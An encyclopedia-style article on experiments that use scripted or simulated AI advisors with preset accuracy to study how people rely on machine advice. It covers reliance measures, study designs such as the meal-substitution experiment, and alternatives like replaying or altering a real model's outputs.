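# Simulated AI advisors with preset accuracy in experiments on human-AI decision-making

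## What a scripted AI advisor is and how the experiments work

A scripted AI advisor is a source of advice that researchers present to participants in an experiment as an artificial intelligence, although they wrote its answers themselves or fixed them in advance. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers use such advisors to study when people follow a machine's recommendation and whether they notice when it is wrong. Researchers can choose what the advisor recommends in each case without needing a trained system, so they control how many of its recommendations are wrong, which ones are wrong, and how confident it appears.

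These experiments belong to a larger body of work on AI-assisted decision-making, in which a person makes decisions with recommendations from an AI. Much of that work uses trained models instead of scripted advisors, but the procedure is nearly the same.

### The steps of an advice experiment

In each round, the participant sees a case, such as an X-ray, a loan application or a photograph of a meal. Researchers pick cases whose right answer they know so that they can tell good advice from bad. In many designs, the participant gives a first answer before seeing the advice. The advice sometimes includes a confidence figure or an explanation. The participant then gives a final answer and moves on to the next case. Researchers pay participants at the end, and the amount may depend on how many answers were right.

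Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people each solve up to 16 RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which the solver infers the missing panel of a pattern. Participants earned more for each correct answer. On every puzzle, they first answered alone, then saw an AI's predicted answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. They were right 37.0% of the time before the advice, 49.8% after it and 48.8% after the explanation. Because each person had answered first, the researchers could attribute the gain to the prediction, not the explanation.

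Their second study did not collect a first answer before showing the advice. A hundred people, in five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles. Four groups saw the advice along with the puzzle and answered once, and the fifth worked alone. The unaided group got 24.6% right, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the advised groups, and served as the baseline in place of first answers. But researchers can't use a group average to determine how a particular person would have answered a particular puzzle without advice. When someone's only answer matches the advice, they can't tell whether she took it from the advisor or worked it out herself.

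To define reliance, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the researcher knows what the person predicted before seeing the advice. The researcher can use that prediction to work out the best result anyone could reach by combining what the person knows with the information in the AI's recommendation, and then compare the actual decisions with that benchmark.

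Asking for a first answer has a drawback, though, because it makes people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used it deliberately as a treatment against careless agreement. This design therefore measures how people treat advice after they have taken a position, which is probably not how most of them use software. It is still the usual design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and counted 20 with a multi-step procedure and 4 that showed the advice at once (some papers did both).

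Payment varies between experiments. Cohen and colleagues paid participants according to the number of puzzles they solved. Buçinca and colleagues paid everyone $2.50 and gave an extra $3 to the best performer in each of three batches, so only three of the 260 people recruited could win it. Raees and Papangelis note that people follow wrong advice less readily when a correct answer is worth a good deal to them. Participants who lose almost nothing by clicking through have little reason to check the advice.

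### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is the observed behavior of following the advice. A person can report high trust in a questionnaire and still overrule the advisor, or distrust it and follow it anyway. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

A participant might sort ten hotel reviews into genuine and fake with an advisor that is right on eight and wrong on two. If she follows six of the eight correct recommendations and one of the two wrong ones, her reliance is seven in ten, her over-reliance is one in two, and her under-reliance is two in eight. Seven of her final answers are right. A second participant who copies every recommendation gets eight right. He scores higher without showing any judgment, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of judgment.

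Now suppose the first participant had also answered before seeing the advice, and had seven right at that stage too. Where the advice was correct, she had been wrong three times, and she switched to the right answer once. Where it was wrong, she had been right both times, and she abandoned one of those answers. The advice changed two of her decisions and left her score where it was. Max Schemmer and colleagues defined two measures in 2023 that pick up such movements, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out formally:

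- Relative AI reliance takes the cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice, and gives the share on which the person ends up right. Hers is one in three.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, and gives the share on which the person stays right. Hers is one in two.

Papers do not all define the older terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, in the same way. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide both by the number of cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, which is five in the example. Their formulas give the participant 20% over-reliance and 40% under-reliance, compared with 50% and 25% under the plain definitions. The same ten decisions therefore suggest that she trusted the advice too little rather than too much. Anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check the denominator.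 Buçinca and colleagues used the plain definition of over-reliance, which is agreement with the advice in cases where the advice is wrong.

### From a full script to a live model

Advisors differ in where their answers come from and in who determines how often they are wrong. In some experiments, no model produces any of the recommendations. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or deny parole. In one part of the session, they used every combination of a candidate's sex, ethnicity, actual record of reoffending and the two possible recommendations, which made 16 cases and meant that the advice was right exactly half the time. In another part, they added a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias and filled it with randomly generated numbers. They wanted to control the size and direction of the bias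 shown, and they concede that the results, especially on how persuasive the AI is, may not carry over to an AI that performs well.

Medical researchers have also used scripted AI advisors in experiments with professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes two such experiments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms and attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all of the advice, and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. More recent experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice had similar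 results.

The next kind of advisor starts from a trained model and overwrites some of its output. If a classifier gets 19 of 20 cases right but the experiment needs five errors, researchers can replace four of the correct answers with wrong ones. The model then produces all of the correct advice but only one of the five errors, so participants may see mistakes that the model would never have made. Researchers can also keep the model's answers and change what is shown with them. In their third study, Cohen and colleagues showed participants ChatGPT-5's answers to questions from the American law school admission test, and in one condition they attached rationales written by human experts.

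To replay advice, researchers store a model's real outputs, then control how often participants see errors by choosing which cases to show. For the second puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles per condition so that six of the predictions were correct and four were wrong, without altering any outputs. The advice came from two quite different systems, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialized puzzle solver, and the selection set the accuracy of both at 60%.

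With a live model, researchers also lose control over the advisor's accuracy, because the system answers during the session and nobody knows beforehand how many of its answers will be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes the clearest examples, which are trials in which physicians consulted GPT-4. In a 2024 trial, access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In a 2025 trial, physicians using the model scored higher on patient management but took more time. By 2026, another trial had reported better diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

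Real models can also make too few errors to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with a trained model over 5,264 observations. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. An advisor set to err on a quarter of its cases would have produced as many errors in 480 observations.

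### The meal experiment

The 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is a useful example because they described their script more openly than most. Designers had hoped that people would use an AI's explanations to catch its mistakes, but research had found that people mostly did not. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that participants were not reading the explanations closely, and that an interface that made them stop and think would help. They called such devices cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or a diagnostic time-out plays the same role.

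Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to name the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement low in carbohydrates and similar in flavor. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about one time in ten and get both choices right about one time in a hundred.

The "simulated AI" recognized the key ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. The researchers say they trained no model because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error the AI would make". Only the recognition step was simulated; the suggested replacements were calculated from a database of flavor molecules. For two ingredients with molecule sets A and B, flavor similarity was the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either, |A∩B| / |A∪B|. The researchers took the ten ingredients closest in flavor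 and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavor similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that is low if either value is low.

Whenever the advisor was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and proposed replacing the second-highest, which on these plates was already a low-carbohydrate food. Participants could see that something was missing if they compared the photograph with the list of recognized ingredients. Errors would have been harder to notice if the advisor had recognized every ingredient but got the carbohydrate content wrong, so the results apply to errors that people can spot by looking.

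Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, the first in each block for practice. Three of the remaining twelve carried wrong advice. The interface changed between blocks, and the authors report on six versions:

- no AI at all
- the suggestion with an explanation, shown at once
- the same, with a confidence figure whenever the advisor was unsure
- the suggestion only on request
- the suggestion only after a first answer, which the participant could then update
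- the suggestion after a wait of 30 seconds

The last three are the cognitive forcing functions. The study ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 199 people remained for analysis.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time when choosing the ingredient to remove, compared with 48% with cognitive forcing. Correct choices on these questions rose from 8% to 27% with cognitive forcing, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. Across all questions, people chose correctly 42% of the time without AI, and 56% and 57% of the time with the two kinds of interface. Cognitive forcing therefore brought no gain in overall accuracy over showing the suggestion at once, and accuracy with both kinds of interface stayed well below the 75% that the advisor reached alone.

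The headline figure covers only the first of the two choices. For the complete decision, ingredient and replacement together, over-reliance was 30% against 26%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over imposing a delay. One drawback was that people did best against wrong advice with the interfaces they liked and trusted least.

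Later work has mostly upheld the finding about forcing, which Raees and Papangelis list among the interventions that improved people's reliance. The other finding, that explanations do little to expose errors, depends on the task. When Cohen and colleagues added explanations from a language model to the law-school questions, participants rejected wrong advice and found the right answer in 47.5% of cases, up from 27.5% when they saw only the prediction. Explanations brought no such gain on the visual puzzles.

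### Where the method comes from

The earliest precursor of the scripted AI advisor is the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, like the old man behind the screen in Frank Baum's novel. Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *Vero* that it arose in the early 1980s, when designers wanted to test computers that understood ordinary language but no such computers existed. Researchers still use it when a technology does not exist yet or is unavailable to them, or when they want to know whether it is worth building. Schecter and colleagues had a person play an AI teammate in video meetings, hidden behind a set of animations. Advice experiments seldom need a hidden person, because the researchers know all the cases beforehand and can prepare a table of answers. Every participant can then get the same ones.

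The sequence of first answer, advice and final answer comes from psychology. In 1995, Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley used the term "judge-advisor decision making" for situations in which one party gives advice and another, the judge, decides. When the answer is a number, researchers in this tradition measure how far the judge moves toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.25.

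A third line of research comes from human factors, the study of how operators work with machines. Researchers there had long set the failure rate of alarms and automated aids in simulated tasks and watched whether operators noticed. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 article on trust in automation already used the phrase "appropriate reliance" in its title. Current researchers credit both this work and research on advice-taking, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) do when explaining the framing of their experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In that experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. The researchers constructed the material so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, both where the two sources agreed and where they conflicted.

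### How common scripted advisors are

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers and sorted the advisors into deep learning models, simpler statistical models, and Wizard of Oz advisors, which researchers simulate. Eleven papers used the third type. Lai and colleagues noted that simulation gives researchers full control over the advisor's behavior without having to build one. They also warned that real models behave in complex ways that are hard to imitate, and that an unrealistic imitation makes results less valid and harder to generalize. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the meal experiment, showed participants 24 photographs of meals with a simulated AI that judged their fat content, again with 75% accuracy.

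Five years later the share looks larger. Raees and Papangelis count simulated advisors in 7 of the 22 studies they review and actual ones in the other 15. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because the later one included only studies that measured appropriate reliance. Those studies need wrong advice, which gives researchers a good reason to script it. The review also classifies advisors only as simulated or actual, so it does not show how many of the 15 actual models had an error rate that the researchers had chosen. Raees and Papangelis repeat the warning about realism and add that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise.

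Both counts depend on what researchers disclose. In *The AI that wasn't* (2025), the economist Collins objects to the practice as deception. Collins cites the meal experiment as one of the more openly disclosed cases and says that invented outputs are common in human-computer interaction research, even where papers are less explicit about them.

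## What the experimenter gains in control, and whether a genuine model could supply it

Researchers usually justify a scripted advisor by the control it gives them. Lai and colleagues list what experimenters had used that control for: adjusting the advisor's accuracy, choosing its type of error and comparing styles of explanation. Behind these uses is a causal argument that papers seldom write out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

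1. To learn what an advisor's accuracy does to reliance, researchers have to change the accuracy and nothing else. The same goes for the type of error.
2. In a genuine model, accuracy changes together with other things that affect reliance, such as the difficulty of the cases, the model's confidence and the quality of its explanations.
3. In a script, researchers can set each of these separately.
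4. So an experiment with a script can identify the effect of accuracy, and an experiment with a genuine model can't.

The argument is sound for some experiments, but it covers fewer of them than its popularity suggests.

### When accuracy has to vary alone

A hospital choosing between two diagnostic products needs to know only how well its doctors will work with each, which researchers can find out by assigning doctors to the products at random. If the doctors do better with one product, the hospital can choose it without knowing whether the reason is its accuracy or its clearer display. Separating the effects of accuracy and display matters when someone wants to explain the difference, or to predict what will happen when the next version makes fewer mistakes.

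Many experiments that preset an AI's accuracy keep it constant. Buçinca and colleagues set it at 75% for every participant and varied the interface. Mishra and colleagues did the same, as did *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), which simulated its AI "to ensure controlled experimentation". In these experiments, random assignment already lets researchers attribute differences between groups to the interface. A genuine model would work just as well if every group saw the same outputs. Fixing the accuracy mainly gives researchers a reliable supply of errors.

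Experiments that vary accuracy itself seem to be rarer. For data on how reliance changes with accuracy, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) looked for randomized experiments with at least two accuracy levels between 50% and 100%, a behavioral measure of reliance and at least 100 participants. Three experiments qualified. In all three, crowd workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, which is a narrow basis for a model of nursing.

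It is also difficult to change only an advisor's accuracy, because making it more accurate means changing some of its answers, so the two groups receive different advice on those cases. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, worked around this by correcting many of a real model's errors. Their participants, mostly dermatologists and primary-care physicians, diagnosed skin diseases from photographs and then saw an AI's suggestion. For half of them, the suggestions came from a neural network that was right on 47% of the images. The other half saw suggestions from a copy in which the researchers had replaced many of the errors with the correct diagnosis, raising its accuracy to 84%. The researchers didn't tell the doctors either figure, but the doctors learned the correct diagnosis after each image and could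 form an impression of the advisor.

The researchers then looked only at the 236 images on which both advisors made the same prediction. Dermatologists changed their list of possible diagnoses in 47% of these cases with the more accurate advisor and 40% with the less accurate one. Primary-care physicians did so in 61% and 54%. Because the images and predictions were the same, the 7-point gap in each group has to come from what the doctors had seen the advisor do on other images. The gap is modest given that the advisors' accuracy differed by 37 percentage points, but the comparison isolates the effect of experienced accuracy about as well as this kind of experiment can.

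### What moves together in a genuine model

There is good evidence that a real model's features vary together. Specialists who examined the network's output for Groh and colleagues found that its correct predictions were often for classic presentations of a disease, such as the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease. Dermatologists who reviewed the images found that the ones doctors had diagnosed most accurately also tended to be classic presentations. The network was therefore correct more often on images where doctors needed less help, so a researcher who simply compares reactions to right and wrong advice is also comparing easy images with hard ones.

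Difficulty matters because people are less likely to give up an answer they are sure of. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, participants whose first answer conflicted with the AI's switched 81.8% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 35.9% of the time at the highest.

The model's confidence also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues showed 302 doctors and other raters the probabilities that a neural network assigned to seven kinds of skin lesion. Raters who disagreed with the network's top diagnosis switched to it more often when the network had rated it far more probable than their own diagnosis. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes experiments in which reliance depended on the person's own confidence, the confidence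 expressed by the AI and the AI's overall performance.

Experiments with a real model can produce misleading results if the model's displayed confidence varies with its accuracy. For example, if a model shows 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, participants who accept any advice marked above 80% and reject the rest will make the correct choice every time without looking at the case. A researcher who ignores the confidence display will wrongly conclude that they can spot the model's errors. A scripted advisor that shows 85% on every case prevents this, because its confidence doesn't indicate which recommendations are wrong.

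The features are more tightly linked in some models than in others, though. Cohen and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5, answering law-school admission questions, often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Its confidence only weakly indicated whether it was correct, so on that task a genuine model already provided some of the separation that researchers use scripts to create. Researchers can also measure difficulty and confidence and adjust for them statistically, but this works poorly when each participant sees only a few errors, and there is no agreed scale for explanation quality.

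### Whether a script breaks the links

Even when researchers write the advice by hand, the advisor's accuracy can be confounded with the difficulty of the cases. If the advisor is always wrong on the same four cases, those cases may be harder than the rest, as with a genuine model. Researchers separate accuracy from difficulty by randomizing which cases get wrong advice.

*Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* (Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 medical students diagnosed patients from a short text and a chest X-ray. For each of nine patients, the researchers prepared one set of AI findings that pointed to the true diagnosis and another that listed plausible findings that weren't there. Each student saw three randomly chosen patients with correct findings, three with incorrect findings and three with none. The students diagnosed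 60% of patients correctly without the AI, 81% with correct findings and 49% with incorrect ones. Any patient could appear in any condition, so differences in difficulty could explain the pattern only by chance, which is possible in a small sample. An ordinary image classifier couldn't have supplied both sets of findings, because it gives one answer for each X-ray.

Scripting also lets researchers vary a single feature in steps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) set the correctness of a model's explanations at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% and tested how well people could predict the model's answers. Compared with fully correct explanations, people's accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% correctness (a difference that could be due to chance), 14.6 points lower at 70% and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Most of the drop had occurred by 70%, and at the two lowest levels no participant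 predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. It would be hard to find four genuine explanation methods that differed only in correctness.

But some scripts replace the old links with a new one. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes a 2026 experiment in which participants judged which of two countries had the larger population, in six questions. Whichever country a participant chose, the AI recommended the other. This guaranteed a disagreement on every question, which researchers need in order to see whether anyone switches. It also made the advisor's accuracy depend on what the participant knew. The AI was right only when the participant's first answer was wrong, so someone who initially got five of the six right had an advisor that was right once. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish whether reliance responds to the AI's accuracy.

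When researchers randomize properly, they identify a real effect, but only for the advisor they simulated. People may react differently to an 80% accurate advisor whose confidence drops before its mistakes than to one whose confidence never changes. If so, an experiment that holds confidence constant correctly measures responses to an advisor that may not exist outside the laboratory. Raees and Papangelis and Lai and colleagues have this problem in mind when they warn about unrealistic simulations. Better randomization doesn't solve it, because randomization itself separates features that normally occur together.

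### How many errors each participant sees

The other gain from scripting is statistical, because the experimenter can fix the number of errors each participant sees. If a genuine model is right 80% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases drawn at random, the number of errors per participant follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 × 0.2 = 4 and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8.

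| Errors among the 20 cases | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7% |
| 2 or 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 5 or 6 | 28% |
| 7 or more | 9% |

The top row is the probability that a participant sees at most one error in 20 trials when the advice is 80% accurate, which is 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.07. A participant who sees no errors has no over-reliance score, and one who sees a single error can only score 0% or 100%. A script avoids both problems by giving every participant exactly four errors.

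A person's score is noisier when the advisor makes fewer errors. If she follows wrong advice with probability p, chance alone gives her score over k errors a variance of p(1 − p)/k. With four errors each, 1/k is 0.25 for everyone. With random draws, it averages about 0.32 among participants who see any errors, because those with one or two errors raise it more than those with six or seven lower it. A study that averages individual scores would therefore need up to 27% more participants with random draws to reach the same precision. The true figure is lower because people also differ from one another, and fixing the number of errors doesn't reduce those differences.

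If the researchers instead analyze all the error trials together, most of this gain disappears. A hundred participants produce about 400 error trials under either method, give or take 18 with random draws. Fixing the number of errors is convenient for such a study, but it does little to justify using a simulated advisor.

A high error rate matters far more, because it reduces the number of participants a study needs. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time in one version of the interface and 35.4% in another. Researchers need about 530 error trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four errors per person, that takes about 130 people per group. At the 2.3% error rate of the lung pathology trial, it would take nearly 1,200. These figures treat every trial as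 independent, but answers from the same person resemble each other, so real studies need more people in either case.

Setting an advisor's accuracy doesn't guarantee enough errors to detect differences between conditions. Cohen and colleagues showed each participant four wrong predictions, which gave 80 error trials for the 20 people in each condition. Participants with language-model explanations rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2% of those trials, compared with 37.5% for participants who saw predicted probabilities. The test across all four conditions gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing two groups of 80 trials can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The researchers say they did no power calculation beforehand and interpret their null results cautiously.

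Some error trials are also uninformative, because a trial can show whether someone abandons a right answer for a wrong one only if that person was right to begin with. If people are right 37% of the time unaided, as in the first puzzle study, and an advisor makes four errors on puzzles of average difficulty, about 16% of participants (0.63⁴) will not have been right on any of the four. Cohen and colleagues dealt with a related problem by ending each block of up to eight puzzles once the participant had disagreed with the model four times. This secured enough disagreements and spared participants some work, but it made the number of puzzles people saw depend on their own answers.

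### The objection that a genuine model would do

Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, argues that researchers now have little technical excuse for simulating an AI, because language models make it easier to build a working one for an experiment. He accepts that real systems give researchers less control. How much less depends on how they use the system, and a live chatbot gives them the least.

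*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which students consulted ChatGPT and the researchers later coded its recommendations from the transcripts. Students who phrased their questions better may have encountered fewer errors. Balancing the errors across conditions, or dropping trials in which ChatGPT made no clear recommendation, would have changed the sample.

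Most of these problems come from using the model live, and researchers can avoid them without writing the advice themselves. They can replay stored outputs, alter a few of them, weaken the model, or push a generative system into making mistakes.

### Replaying stored outputs on selected cases

In replay, researchers start with a large pool of cases whose answers they know. They save the model's prediction, confidence and explanation for each case, and sort the cases into those the model got right and those it got wrong. Then they draw as many as they want from each group and show the same set to every participant.

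Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, trained a model on more than a million loans from a lending platform, and its recommendations were right 85% of the time. For the test, they chose eight loans on which it was right and four on which it was wrong, so participants worked with an advisor that was 66.7% accurate. They also balanced the errors by type, so that the model recommended making two bad loans and refusing two good ones. If they had drawn 12 loans at random, they could have expected 1.8 errors on average, and one draw in seven would have contained none.

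Replay therefore gives the experimenter the exact error count and much of the control over error type. It also keeps the model's real errors, along with the confidence and explanation that accompanied each one, which are hard to invent. But the experimenter can't vary these features independently, and the wrong predictions still fall on the cases that are hard for the model.

Choosing cases by correctness also introduces a selection bias. The cases a model gets wrong are unusual, and the experiment contains too many of them. In the loan study they make up 15% of the pool and 33% of the test. Part of this bias is easy to correct by weighting the results by the model's real error rate. Suppose participants decide correctly on 90% of cases with right advice and 40% of cases with wrong advice. They would score 73.3% in the test and 82.5% after weighting. The correction assumes people would treat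 each piece of advice the same way if errors were rarer, which may not be true.

It also can't fix a comparison between groups that saw different cases. The two models that Cohen and colleagues used fail on different puzzles, so the researchers had to pick puzzles separately for each condition to reach 60% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 10 of 16 puzzles in the earlier study, so 60% was close to its normal performance. The specialized puzzle solver was right on 87.9% of its test data, so reaching 60% meant including far more of its failures than an ordinary sample would contain. If participants caught more of the solver's errors, the reason may be either the probabilities they were shown or those particular puzzles.

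The researchers also favored hard puzzles to give participants a reason to consult the AI. Their pool included puzzles that most people in the first study had got wrong. Without advice, people did considerably worse on the second set than on the first. People rely more on advice when they are struggling, so results from this set probably overstate how much they would rely on it for puzzles of ordinary difficulty.

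Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing cases at random within each group and by using more than one set of cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sampled ten sequences of 30 problems with their AI recommendations and randomly assigned each participant to one sequence. Several people see each sequence, so researchers can compare participants who received identical advice, and using ten sequences keeps the overall result from depending on one unusual set of problems. This is a good compromise between a new random draw for each person and a single fixed sequence for everyone.

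### Altering some of a model's outputs

Overwriting a model's answers on randomly chosen cases changes its accuracy without changing how difficult the cases are. Groh and colleagues did this to make their advisor more accurate, and others have done it to make one less accurate. For example, Collins describes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues flipped some of a model's predictions.

Tschandl and colleagues first found that raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probabilities. They then made a faulty version by switching the probabilities wherever the network favored the right diagnosis, so that it favored a random wrong one. Among 155 raters who saw both versions, the median change from consulting the AI was a gain of 9.5% with the regular predictions and a loss of 6.3% with the faulty ones, which could mislead even the most experienced raters.

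Errors added to a model's output may be less realistic than those left after correcting it. When Groh and colleagues corrected errors, the remaining mistakes were the network's own, except on images it had classified as "other", where the researchers displayed a randomly chosen rarer disease. With wrong suggestions, the accuracy of doctors' leading diagnosis in that study fell by only 1.2 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. Tschandl and colleagues had to invent their errors, and a random wrong diagnosis could be shown with the high probability that the network had given to the right one. Genuine networks do make confident mistakes, but perhaps not on lesions as clear as these.

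The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that manufactured errors do more harm than genuine ones. Tschandl's raters chose among seven diagnoses and began with an accuracy of 63.6%. The doctors in the other study typed their diagnoses freely, and the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right only 27% of the time, so they had fewer correct answers that wrong advice could change.

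Altered outputs work best when the advice is a bare answer. If the model also gives reasons, they no longer fit the altered answer. The researchers then have to write new ones, and each one they write makes the advice more scripted.

### Weakening a model by withholding data

As Collins points out, statistical models trained on tidy data often beat people by a wide margin. When they do, participants do best by leaving the decision to the model. Such a model is useful for studying whether people refuse good advice, but it leaves little room for collaboration. One way to weaken the model is to withhold data from it.

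A researcher might train a model to predict students' exam results from their earlier grades alone, while showing participants both grades and attendance. The model will then make genuine errors, concentrated among students whose attendance changed a lot. Participants have a sound reason to overrule it in those cases, like a doctor who has noticed something that isn't in the patient's file. This is probably the most natural form of disagreement between a person and a machine, and errors that a researcher writes by hand rarely have such a coherent cause.

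In return, the researcher gives up precise control of the error rate, which depends on how much the missing information matters. Withholding more data also makes the model less accurate while giving participants a larger information advantage, so if they rely on the model less, the researcher can't tell which change caused it. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the same information from both the model and the participants. Jakubik and colleagues cut their loan data from 150 features to six to keep the task manageable, and participants saw those six. With this design, participants have no extra information, so they lose their best reason for overruling the model.

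### Inducing errors in a generative system

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model asked the same question many times may answer correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Researchers can save one answer of each kind and assign them to participants at random. This reproduces the design of Lyell and colleagues, with correct and incorrect advice on the same case, using text that a genuine system produced. The selection bias returns in a different form, however, because the method excludes questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

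For other questions, researchers can give the model instructions that participants don't see, such as to defend a particular wrong answer, or feed it a false premise. This preserves the model's fluent prose and, if the system runs live, its ability to respond to follow-up questions. But a model defending an assigned answer may argue differently from one that has made a mistake on its own. It may also refuse, hint at the right answer or change course partway through, so someone has to check every output. The resulting errors are about as artificial as scripted ones, and their content is less predictable.

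Experimenters already use milder steering in the opposite direction, to help a model answer correctly. Cohen and colleagues noticed that Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so they added a short description of the numbers to the prompts for those puzzles. They left the resulting explanations unedited. The outputs were genuine, but the accuracy of such an advisor depends on both the model and the prompt. The researchers also used an ordinary chat interface that didn't reveal the sampling settings, so nobody can regenerate the same outputs exactly. Saving the outputs solves this for the experiment itself, but not for anyone who wants new advice from the same source.

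### Systems and error rates that do not exist yet

The best reply to the objection is that experiments with a genuine model can only show how people treat existing models. Groh and colleagues built their 84% accurate advisor to anticipate systems more accurate than those available. Primary-care physicians using the real network, which was 47% accurate, were still five percentage points less accurate than unaided dermatologists. With the 84% advisor, they were four points more accurate. A health service would benefit from knowing this before deciding which patients to send to a specialist. Replaying the real network's outputs could not have shown this difference without an extreme selection of images.

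Still, simulating a future system requires guessing which mistakes will remain. Groh and colleagues chose at random which errors to correct. A better network would probably have fixed the easier ones first, leaving errors mostly on atypical images, where doctors are also weakest. Doctors might find those errors harder to catch than the random ones in the experiment, so the estimated benefit may be somewhat too high. Researchers can check the guess once a system of that accuracy exists.

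The case for simulation is stronger for failures that researchers would not want to wait for. Tschandl and colleagues built their faulty AI to represent a model given images unlike its training data, or one that an attacker has tampered with. Lyell and colleagues argue that simulation lets researchers test safety before a system reaches patients, and that giving wrong findings to clinicians treating real people, in order to study over-reliance, would be neither feasible nor ethical.

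Very low error rates are harder to study. If an advisor errs once in a hundred cases, a script produces as few errors as a genuine model does, and researchers who raise the rate to get more data are no longer studying a rare error. With 100 random cases and a 1% error rate, 37% of participants would see no error. A script or a replayed set can instead include exactly one error in each session, though the used-car comparison would then need about 530 people per group.

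None of this helps a researcher who wants an advisor that is 75% accurate at sorting hotel reviews or judging loans. Models that accurate have existed for years, and the researcher could get the errors by replaying their outputs.

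## Accuracy as set, received and stated

A paper's description of its AI as 75% accurate can mean several things. Suppose a researcher writes advice on 40 hotel reviews and makes 30 of the recommendations correct. The set accuracy, the share of advice that the researcher scripts to be correct, is 75%. If each participant sees a random 20 of the reviews, one may get 17 correct recommendations and another 13. The realized accuracy, the share of advice a participant receives that is correct, is then 85% for the first and 65% for the second.

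Unless someone tells these participants which reviews were fake, they can count only the errors they catch, so a participant who catches one error in 20 reviews may think the advisor is 95% accurate. The instructions may also have given a figure, the stated accuracy, which can match any of the others or none. People respond differently to each figure, so if a paper reports only one, readers must work out the others.

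### What counts as correct advice

Even the set accuracy depends on a scoring rule. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, participants wearing a headset had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a real building would get them a cup soonest, counting both the walk and the queue. On every trial, one machine was best, two were middling and one was worst. Over eight trials with each display, the simulated AI recommended the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. The researchers gave half a point for a middling recommendation, so the AI scored (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75, which they report as its accuracy.

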